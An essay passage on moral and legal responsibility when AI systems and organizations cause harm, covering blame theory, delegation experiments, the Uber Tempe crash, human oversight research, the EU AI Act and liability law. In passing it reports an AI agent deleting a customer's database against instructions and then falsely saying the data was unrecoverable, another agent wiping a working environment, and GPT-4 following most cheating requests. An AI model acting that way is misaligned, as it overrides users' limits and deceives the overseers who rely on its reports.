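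Suppose the office trained the model on 10,000 past stoppages, and 600 of these were wrong because the claimant's form was still waiting to be scanned. Only 150 of the 600 claimants appealed. The other 450 wrong decisions appear in the training data as correct, so the model learns to make the same mistake with similar claimants.

Nobody wrote a rule that harms people whose post is slow, but a data scientist chose to count a decision as correct if no one had appealed. Anyone who works with such records should ask how many people with good grounds for an appeal make one. This is the sort of new object of responsibility Llorca Albareda has in mind. The fault resembles the original programmer's, since both used a convenient record in place of the fact that mattered. The manager is also to blame, for the same reason as before.

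The model makes the investigation harder, especially if an outside company trained it and will not release the data, but it barely changes how blame is distributed. The caseworker in the original office bore little blame because they had no power to restart the payment, and the model has not replaced anyone who bore more.

The AI agent does replace someone. It reads the claimant's file, sends a reminder and asks the scanning contractor whether a form has arrived. The contractor's own AI agent searches its index and replies that there is no record. The office's agent then stops the payment and closes the file.

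Finding out what went wrong may take some time. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 publications, reports that errors are harder to trace when several agents produce a result together, because even the developers may not understand the steps in between. In this case, a log of the messages would probably be enough to find the error. It would show that one agent asked whether the form had arrived and the other answered only whether anyone had indexed it. Two clerks could easily have had the same misunderstanding.

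Suppose the office had instead hired a temporary caseworker, Tom, and given him the same instructions and powers. Tom knew the post room was slow, but he stopped the payment without asking anyone to look through the unopened mail. Tom would deserve some of the blame, but the AI agent, which had the same information and did the same thing, deserves none if it is not a moral agent.

Tom's share of the blame does not automatically pass to the manager, because the manager gave the same careless instructions in both cases. Often the manager should have been more careful with the agent, since it has no conscience and nothing to lose. A manager who gives an agent broad powers without testing it is then more culpable than one who trusts an experienced colleague. But if the manager had tested the agent carefully and it still failed in an unexpected way, part of the blame that Tom would have deserved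 falls on nobody.

The AI gap is therefore usually the organizational gap, except that a machine has replaced one of the people who could have been to blame. How much this matters depends on how much discretion that person had. Weber's official has little discretion and bears little blame for following the rules, so replacing him makes little difference. A doctor, a judge or a senior caseworker decides a great deal and can be to blame for deciding carelessly. If an AI agent takes over those decisions, the people who deployed it may not deserve enough blame to make up for what the human would have deserved.

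### The Accountability Horizon theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue for a sharper break between AI and earlier organizations. They present a theorem that no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can be legitimate once AI agents become autonomous enough. On their account, more audits or transparency would help only if they also reduced the agents' autonomy.

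They model groups of people and AI agents who influence one another. For each type of outcome, every member *i* receives a share of responsibility, *ρ*ᵢ. The shares must satisfy four axioms:

1. Attributability: a member with a share had some causal effect on the outcome.
2. Foreseeability bound: a member's share is no larger than *κ*ᵢ, the probability of the outcome given what the member did and knew. In symbols, *ρ*ᵢ ≤ *κ*ᵢ.
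3. Non-vacuity: at least one member has a share of at least *τ*, a fixed number above zero.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops, in which members influence one another in a circle that includes at least one person and one AI agent. An AI agent has more executive autonomy the more often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve. It has more epistemic autonomy the less its supervisor's beliefs reveal about its own. Multiply these two figures for each AI agent that belongs to such a loop, and let Λ be the lowest result. If the smallest loop has *n* members, no shares satisfy all the axioms when

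Λ > 1 − 1/*n*

Suppose a caseworker and an AI agent respond to each other, so that *n* = 2 and the limit is 0.5. The agent's executive autonomy is 0.8 and its epistemic autonomy is 0.75, so Λ = 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is above the limit. The proof, which does not use the third axiom, concerns an outcome that only these two can affect, so nobody else can have a share under the first axiom. Neither of them can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ = 0.4, by a lemma, so neither can have a share above 0.4 under the second axiom. Together they can bear at most 0.8, but completeness requires the shares to total 1, so at least a fifth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

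The lemma cannot be right in general. Every possible outcome is one of two types, "the payment stops" or "the payment continues". If only the caseworker and the agent can affect whether it stops, only they can affect whether it continues, so the lemma applies to both types. It would then limit the caseworker to a probability of at most 0.4 for each, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The mistake is to treat a lack of information about the agent's reasoning as a limit on how probable an outcome can be. A caseworker who has no idea how the agent reasons may still know that it stops nine payments out of ten.

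The second axiom is also implausible. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone on the way home, and does. The driver's share of responsibility could be at most 0.0001. If nobody else contributed, the shares cannot add up to 1, so the axioms conflict even without an AI or a loop. Yet Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that groups without loops can always assign responsibility properly. Their proof of this below the limit assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1, but here the only probability is 0.0001. Thompson's standard avoids this result because it bases responsibility on whether someone should have expected that kind of mistake, and does not make their responsibility proportional to its probability.

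Attributability is reasonable, but the model applies it to too few people. It takes the behaviour of everyone in the loop as given and leaves out the enablers who determined that behaviour. In the benefits office, the manager chose the agent's instructions and powers. A different choice would have changed the outcome, so the manager had a causal effect on it and could have a share of the responsibility.

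Completeness assumes much of what the theorem is supposed to establish. It requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, which rules out pure accidents. If the shares need only add up to some lower total *γ*, the limit rises to 1 − *γ*/*n*. Tibebu and Shemtaga add that the impossibility disappears if only the group as a whole, rather than each individual, must have caused the outcome. Pettit could therefore accept the result and assign the rest of the blame to the organization.

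The evidence does not show that real systems are near the limit either. The limit is 0.667, and in the paper's examples, a hospital with three AI systems has a Λ of 0.175 and a trading firm has a Λ of 0.621. Tibebu and Shemtaga exceed the limit only by raising the trading agents' autonomy further, and they chose these figures for illustration. They also generated 3,000 random groups by computer, but this tested whether their formulas agree with one another, not whether the model describes real organizations.

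Even a corrected theorem might not separate AI from organizations. In the model, people differ from AI agents only in whether biology or an algorithm produces their decisions. A colleague who often acts without approval and keeps their beliefs private could have the same two autonomy figures as an AI agent. Such colleagues are common in offices, as are loops in which each person reacts to what the others did.

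## Delegation, human oversight and blame that falls on the wrong person

People sometimes blame one person for a harm when someone else deserves the blame. The claimant in the benefits office may be furious with the caseworker on the phone, who could not restart the payment, and never hear of the manager who gave the AI agent careless instructions. Economists and psychologists have studied how blame moves when people hand a decision to someone or something else. Their findings matter for the most common AI safeguard, having a person approve or supervise what the system does, because that person may also be the easiest to blame.

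### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether this works. They put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to divide, with each point worth three Swiss francs. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give himself and the second player 9 each and the other two 1 each. He could instead let the second player choose between these two divisions. One of the other two could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

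| How the unfair division came about | Average points taken from the first player | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The first player delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The first player delegated to a die, which chose it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

The first two rows come from a version with 144 people. The last row comes from a separate version with 132 people, in which a computerized die chose the unfair division 40% of the time. First players in that version who chose the unfair division themselves lost 4.64 points, so delegating to the die also reduced punishment, but by less than delegating to a person did.

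Delegating was the most profitable choice for the first player, and many seem to have realized this. Only 17% delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when someone could. When another group played ten rounds, delegation rose from 53% in the first five to 66% in the last five, and the players who lost out did not learn to punish the first player more.

Punishing the second player was reasonable, because that player chose freely and gained from the choice. The first player gained just as much and could have guaranteed a fair division, but lost only a third as many points.

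Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility based on how much each person's action raised the probability of the unfair result. Let *p* be that probability before anyone acts, and *q* the probability once the first player has delegated. If the second player then chooses the unfair division, the shares are

first player: (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)  second player: (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)

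Suppose the first player can only divide the points fairly or delegate, and is equally likely to do either. If 40% of second players choose unfairly, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4. The first player's share is then 0.2/0.8, or 25%, and the second player's is 75%. This measure predicted punishments better than measures based on how unequal the result was or how unkind each player's action was.

### Handing a task to a machine

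Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared human and machine delegates. Their 149 participants solved ten visual puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's bonus. About half could delegate to another participant, and the rest to an algorithm with the same error rate as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4.

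Most people were generous even after a failure. In the group with human delegates, choosers who had relied on their own wrong answer received 73 cents on average and those who had delegated received 83 cents, which was not a significant difference. In the group with the algorithm, the averages were 85 cents and €1.30, which was a significant difference. People were therefore more lenient towards choosers who had delegated, but only when the delegate was an algorithm.

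This evidence is fairly weak, because the experiment did not test whether the benefit of delegating was significantly larger with a machine than with a person. The result also differs from Bartling and Fischbacher's, where a human delegate took most of the punishment, possibly because their delegates made a selfish choice, while those in the puzzle experiment made honest mistakes and gained nothing from them. Participants did not exploit the leniency, since about the same share delegated in both groups.

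Machines may have a larger effect on what people are willing to ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

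| Who reported, and how participants instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| They chose examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and his co-authors think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for one. But setting a dial to "maximize profit" is a poor excuse, because the only way to earn more in this task was to misreport the rolls, and anyone who understood the task should have expected the machine to do that.

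In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human delegate and for a language model. They did not ask the model to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that human delegates obeyed 42% of requests for full cheating, although they could earn a bonus by obeying, while GPT-4 obeyed 93%. When the task was to declare income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the figures were 26% for human delegates and 61% for GPT-4.

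The measure from the Zurich experiment suggests that people who delegate to such an obedient machine should get more of the blame. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will delegate a request to cheat. If the delegate obeys 42% of such requests, the person who made the request bears 27% of the responsibility for the cheating. If the delegate obeys 93%, the person bears 87%. The remaining 13% would belong to the machine, which cannot deserve it if it is not a moral agent.

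These experiments used small stakes and models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models. Developers can also lower these rates. Of the measures Köbis and colleagues tried, adding a sentence to each request to explicitly forbid misreporting worked best, while general reminders about honesty worked less well. Delegating to machines does not always make people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found that it made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

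### Whom people blame when a machine does harm

People are often less angry when an algorithm does something wrong than when a person does. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked participants in eight studies to judge discrimination against women in hiring, mostly at a fictional technology company. In one study, 770 people read that either a personnel specialist or a self-learning algorithm had given women lower ratings. Their outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, seemingly because they thought the algorithm was less prejudiced. In another study, the difference disappeared when participants read that the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly.

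In the last study, 225 men rated whether the company was legally liable, giving an average of 67 when a person had discriminated and 49 when the algorithm had. The company seems to have escaped some blame by using software, though some of the difference may be justified. Participants had read that the lawsuit required proof of *intentional* discrimination, and discrimination by an algorithm is weaker evidence of a company's intentions than discrimination by a manager. The company could still be to blame for failing to test the algorithm.

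The evidence on how people see algorithms is also mixed. In *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) found in four studies with 1,252 participants that people attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a person who did the same thing.

John Danaher, an Irish legal philosopher, worries that the responsibility gap will lead to a retribution gap. He argues that when an agent causes harm, people want to hold someone responsible and punish them, so they will sometimes want to punish someone when nobody deserves it.

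Danaher warns that people might then punish someone innocent, or that companies might encourage them to blame the machine. He also warns that people might lose trust in the law if their desire for punishment often goes unsatisfied.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) tested the psychological premise with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read a version of Sparrow's story, in which a general sends out an aircraft whose pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either a man or an AI system, and participants rated how responsible the pilot and the general were from 1 to 7.

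Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human pilot, but on average rated it above the midpoint of the scale. They held the general more responsible when he sent the AI than when he sent the human, but less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. The average rating for pilot and general together was about the same in both versions. The pattern was similar in all three countries, although in Japan the AI pilot's rating was not significantly different from the midpoint.

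This only partly supports Danaher's premise. The study asked about responsibility, not punishment, and did not let participants assign responsibility to the system's makers. Holding the general more responsible may also be correct, since he decided to send a weapon that could make such a choice. The responsibility participants gave to the machine should worry almost everyone in this debate, because some of it may belong to a person.

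### Moral crumple zones

The people closest to an automated system often get too much blame rather than too little. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, although a moral crumple zone protects the system and harms its operator. The subpostmasters whom the Post Office prosecuted over errors in Horizon are a severe example.

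One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators believed there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank that remained full. Managers had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

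Her main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and the crew did not regain control. Pilots of highly automated aircraft spend most of a flight monitoring computers, so they get little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. They then have to do it without warning when the instruments are least reliable. This helps explain the crew's mistake, though it is natural to blame them because they could have corrected it fairly easily.

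Elish does not deny that the operators in these cases made mistakes, but she objects that attention to the last mistake hides the people who designed the controls, set the procedures and decided how much training to give. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, the operators are blamed for what the enablers did.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat at the wheel to monitor the system and take over if necessary. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its official report on the crash as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

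According to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*, the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and did not brake in time. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the software was driving. A few months earlier, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

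The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez failed to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. He called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the organization's actions and decisions, according to the industrial safety magazine ISHN.

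Uber and Vasquez faced very unequal legal consequences. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

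Vasquez met the conditions of control and knowledge well enough to deserve some blame, so she is not simply a scapegoat. Her job was to watch the road, she knew that the car was experimental, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake.

But Uber's managers had good reason to expect a driver to stop paying attention. Visual Expert, a website on human perception, criticizes the official finding because research shows that people become less vigilant and react more slowly after even short periods of monitoring a highly automated car. By Thompson's standard, the managers were at fault, because such a lapse was probable and they removed the second person who might have noticed it. Vasquez therefore deserved part of the blame, but the managers received no criminal penalty for their share.

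Companies may similarly blame the people who work with AI agents for the agents' mistakes. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes how Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a defect in a cloud service in December 2025. The agent deleted and rebuilt the whole working environment, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to "user error", because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. Amazon's rule that two people must approve such changes did not cover AI agents.

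Someone could have limited the agent's permissions before it began, so Medsker and Virmani's claim that no human could have prevented the failure is true only of the moments afterward. The engineer deserves some of the blame if he or she chose to give the agent such broad permissions. But if the engineer merely used the access that the company had provided, the blame belongs mainly to whoever decided that the approval rule should not apply to agents.

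### Whether overseers catch errors

Governments and companies often promise that a person will check an AI system's decisions. This adapts a remedy that organizations have long used, review by a colleague or superior. Such review works only if the reviewer can find an error and stop it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, compared 41 such policies with research on how people use automated advice. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that the policies require. In his earlier experiments with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, participants who received an algorithm's risk scores could not reliably judge the accuracy of the scores or of their own predictions.

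Later studies support much of this. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better. Human review is therefore least likely to improve average accuracy when the AI is better than people, which is when an office has the best reason to automate.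 Review may still prevent rare mistakes that would be obvious to a person, a benefit that average accuracy does not measure.

Green also objects that a promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable. An agency that might otherwise have rejected the system can say that a human makes the final decision, and then blame that human when something goes wrong. He would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use the system.

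### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, policing and public benefits. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

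Article 26 also requires organizations using such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties fall on developers and organizations rather than on the overseer personally, which makes it harder for a company to satisfy the law just by naming someone to blame.

The duties were due to apply in August 2026. Medsker and Virmani report that the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed meaningful enforcement. The new dates are December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and benefits, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as machinery.

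The Act requires most of what an overseer needs, but an overseer can be aware of automation bias and still be unable to resist it. The Act also does not expressly require that overseers have enough time, although a court might interpret its wording on support to include this.

### When it is fair to blame the overseer

Medsker and Virmani list three things an overseer needs: information about what the system proposes, why, which data it used and whether the action is reversible; enough time to evaluate that information; and the authority to refuse, enforced by the system's design. These correspond closely to knowledge and control, the usual conditions of blame, since people without information or time may lack knowledge, and people who cannot refuse lack control.

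The Dutch officials who examined childcare applications did not have the right information, because they saw high risk scores without the reasons for them. An AI agent's own explanation may not be enough either. In 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database after he had forbidden changes, then falsely told him that he could not restore the data. An overseer therefore needs records that the agent cannot alter. Written instructions did not stop the agent, but removing its permission to change the database would have.

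Simple arithmetic can show whether a reviewer has enough time. Suppose the benefits office's AI agent proposes stopping 400 claimants' payments a day, and 24 of these proposals are wrong because the claimant's form is still in the post room. One caseworker has seven hours to approve them all, or 63 seconds each. Searching the unopened post for a form takes 15 minutes, so the caseworker could search for only 28 claimants' forms a day. If nothing in the files shows which cases are doubtful, the caseworker would find fewer than two of the 24 errors on average.

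Blaming the caseworker for approving the other 22 would be unfair. It would be fairer to blame the manager who set the workload, even if a written policy gave the caseworker full authority to refuse. That authority would also mean little if the manager penalized anyone who fell behind. But suppose one file contains a note that the claimant has proof of posting, and the caseworker approves the stoppage without reading the note. If 63 seconds was enough to read it, the caseworker deserves some blame for that decision. A caseworker who knows that the checks are meaningless should also speak up, as the engineers who opposed Challenger's launch did about its seals.

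An office can make the reviewer's task more manageable by asking for approval only when an action would be harmful or hard to reverse. It can also test whether reviewers catch wrong decisions. Airports test the staff who screen luggage by inserting false images of weapons among the real X-rays. The benefits office could likewise add 20 stoppages it knows are wrong to the caseworker's queue. If the caseworker catches only three, the manager knows that the review does not protect claimants. A manager who keeps relying on it deserves most of the blame for the next wrong stoppage, even though the caseworker approved it.

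## Liability that does not need a culprit

A court can order the benefits office to repay the claimant without deciding whether the manager, the programmer or nobody deserves the blame. Many legal rules make someone pay for a harm in this way. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish three grounds for liability. The first is fault, which requires a culprit. The other two, which do not, are having been well placed to prevent the harm and having benefited from the activity that caused it.

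### Employers and producers

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If a courier carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can claim from the delivery company, even if the company chose, trained and supervised the courier well. The rule works because the company controls how its couriers work and has more money than they do. But in English and American law, the cyclist must show that the courier did something wrong.

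Strict liability does not require proof of fault. Its most familiar form is product liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product however careful the producer was. The usual justification is that the producer can estimate the harm in advance and include the cost in the price. Suppose a company sells 200,000 kettles a year and a weak switch burns one buyer in 50,000, at an average cost of £40,000. The company will pay four claims a year, or £160,000, which adds 80p to the cost of each kettle. If a better switch costs 50p more and prevents three of the four burns, the company spends £100,000 to save £120,000. It therefore has a reason to fit the better switch even if no court would find it negligent for using the old one. This reasoning fails if the company cannot estimate the harm or would go bankrupt before paying for it.

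### Corporate manslaughter

Unlike compensation, a criminal conviction condemns someone. For a long time, English courts could convict a company of manslaughter only if prosecutors showed that one very senior person, usually a director, had been grossly negligent. The courts refused to add together the failings of several people, and the prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise failed under these rules. Roper (2022), in *The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, reports that prosecutors charged 30 companies under the old law and won convictions against eight, all of them small.

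According to the official notes on the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (2007), a conviction no longer depends on any individual's guilt. The jury must find that the way an organization managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. Senior management must have played a substantial part, but prosecutors can combine the failings of several managers. The court can impose an unlimited fine and order the organization to publicize its conviction, much as French proposed. The Act still requires fault, so an organization with reasonable safeguards is not guilty even if someone dies.

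By April 2021, prosecutors had charged 42 organizations under the Act and convicted 29, a much better rate than before. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter*, which covers only England and Wales, counts 40 prosecutions and 29 convictions from 2011 to 2023. But the Act has worked mainly against small companies. Roper's figures imply that prosecutors convicted 28 of the 36 small and medium-sized organizations they charged, or 78%, but only one of the six large ones.

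Many critics attribute the low number of prosecutions to the requirement to prove that senior managers were involved, since in a large organization they are usually far removed from the death. Roper thinks the difficulty of investigating and enforcing such cases matters more, and adds that large organizations can afford better lawyers. One hospital trust spent nearly £500,000 on a successful defence, while some tiny companies never entered a plea. Six cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but both imply that the Act works least well in cases where responsibility is hardest to trace.

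A case in February 2026 was due to be the first corporate manslaughter trial of a very large organization. Two pest control contractors had died beside a factory where leaking nitrogen had displaced the oxygen. On the third day, prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in return for guilty pleas to a safety offence, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Double fatality corporate manslaughter trial of a VLO* (2026), an account by barristers for one of the two defendants. That company avoided a manslaughter conviction, but the judge fined it £2,475,000, more than the £2 million that Greenfeeds was fined in 2022 for corporate manslaughter after two of its workers drowned in a tanker of pig feed.

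Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026) describes another way to convict a company, introduced in June 2026. A company now commits an offence if one of its senior managers commits that offence while acting within their authority. This makes it easier to convict the company, but prosecutors must first find a guilty manager.

The largest test of the 2007 Act may be the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026) reports that police sent prosecutors their full case files in September 2026 and prosecutors have promised decisions by June 2027. According to Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*, lawyers expect difficulties because there are many possible defendants and the chains of responsibility are complex.

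### The European rules on defective software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is the clearest attempt to extend one of these rules to AI. It replaces the 1985 product liability rules and applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, and its preamble counts AI developers as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety.

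Several provisions deal with the problem of many hands. The manufacturer of a product is liable for defective components that it chose to include, so a victim need not work out which supplier made the mistake. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it or puts it to use counts as its manufacturer. When several companies are liable, the victim can recover the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide the cost.

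The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover a benefit that is stopped by mistake. Most victims of Robodebt, the Dutch childcare scandal and Horizon lost money, homes or reputations, so a similar law would have given them little help unless they became ill. The Directive also exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside any business.

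In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. If a victim proved that a company had broken a duty of care, courts could often have presumed that this breach caused the AI system to act as it did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People who suffer purely financial loss or discrimination must therefore still rely mainly on national law.

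### One claim under two sets of rules

Suppose Elena, who has diabetes, uses an app that learns from her glucose readings and recommends insulin doses. Two weeks after an update, the app recommends too high a dose. She faints, breaks her wrist and loses €4,000 in wages.

| Point at issue | Ordinary fault liability | New product rules |
|---|---|---|
| Was the developer careless? | Elena must prove it | Irrelevant |
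| Was the app defective? | Useful evidence, but not enough | Elena must prove it, unless a presumption helps her |
| Did this cause the injury? | Elena must connect the carelessness to her fall | The court presumes it if the app was defective and such defects typically cause such injuries |
| Who has to produce the test records? | Depends on national procedure | The developer, once Elena shows that her claim is plausible |
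| What if nobody could have discovered the defect? | The developer was probably not careless | The developer escapes liability if it proves this |

Under fault liability, Elena must show what a careful developer would have done differently. If the developer tested the app on thousands of past cases and had doctors check the results, Elena will probably lose, even though the advice was wrong.

Under the Directive, she only has to show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Her dose history and a doctor's letter may be enough to make the claim plausible, and the developer must then disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the developer refuses, or if the app obviously malfunctioned, for instance by recommending ten times her usual dose. If the dose was only slightly too high and the model is too complex for her to prove a defect, she can still succeed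 by showing that one is likely. The developer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The developer remains liable even if the error arrived in an update after Elena installed the app, because the developer controlled the update. It does not owe less if a pharmacist's mistake contributed to her fall, but it may owe less if Elena ignored a clear warning.

The last row of the table covers the cases where Matthias's argument is strongest, in which careful people had no reason to look for a fault. But the legal defence is narrower than the moral excuse. A developer may be blameless for not running a very expensive test and still be liable if the scientific knowledge of the time would have allowed someone to find the defect. EU countries can also remove this defence in some circumstances.

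A product can also cause harm without being defective. Custers and colleagues imagine a drone that swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and lands on someone. The drone did what its makers intended and may have saved hundreds of lives. The injured person might therefore receive nothing under product liability, although the drone's operator chose to fly it and profited from the flight. Strict liability for operators would cover this case.

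### Rulings on chatbots and cars

Courts have mostly refused to let companies blame their chatbots. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not responsible for its chatbot's false statement about a discount. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that the tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the airline's liability was formally based on fault.

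A German court went further in May 2026. A chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company, had falsely described the company's two managing doctors as specialists, and the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The judgment, available from the association, orders the company to stop making the claims but threatens penalties only for culpable breaches of the order. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

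Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) describes another German case, in which Google's AI summaries falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know they should check such answers. A Munich court disagreed, partly because only Google could correct the system, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*. The court temporarily barred Google from repeating the statements.

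American courts have been less consistent. In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI over a ChatGPT answer that was plainly false. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* (2026), one reason was that the user knew ChatGPT might make things up. A similar argument failed for Google in Munich. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July 2026 to get Robby Starbuck's suit dismissed. That ruling lets the case continue but does not decide who is right.

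In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot system killed Naibel Benavides. The jury held the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone, responsible for the other two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The criminal proceedings after the Uber crash in Tempe did not divide responsibility between the driver and the company in this way.

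A 2025 California law also bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. A company can therefore no longer use Matthias's gap as a defence in itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

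### AI agents and the law of agency

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The principal is bound by what the agent does with real or apparent authority. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) proposes treating an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. This rule would protect outsiders well. Suppose a hotel lets its AI agent spend up to €5,000 on supplies, and the agent orders €40,000 worth of towels. The hotel would have to pay if it had led the supplier to believe that the agent could place such orders.

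A hotel could dismiss or sue a human buyer who had exceeded a spending limit, but an AI agent has no job or savings to lose. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, also points out that an AI agent, unlike a human one, has a developer who shapes its behaviour. If the agent ignored the limit because of a flaw in the model, the developer should bear at least part of the loss. But the hotel may recover nothing if its contract with the developer excludes such claims. Agency law would thus settle whom the supplier can sue, but not who should finally bear the loss.

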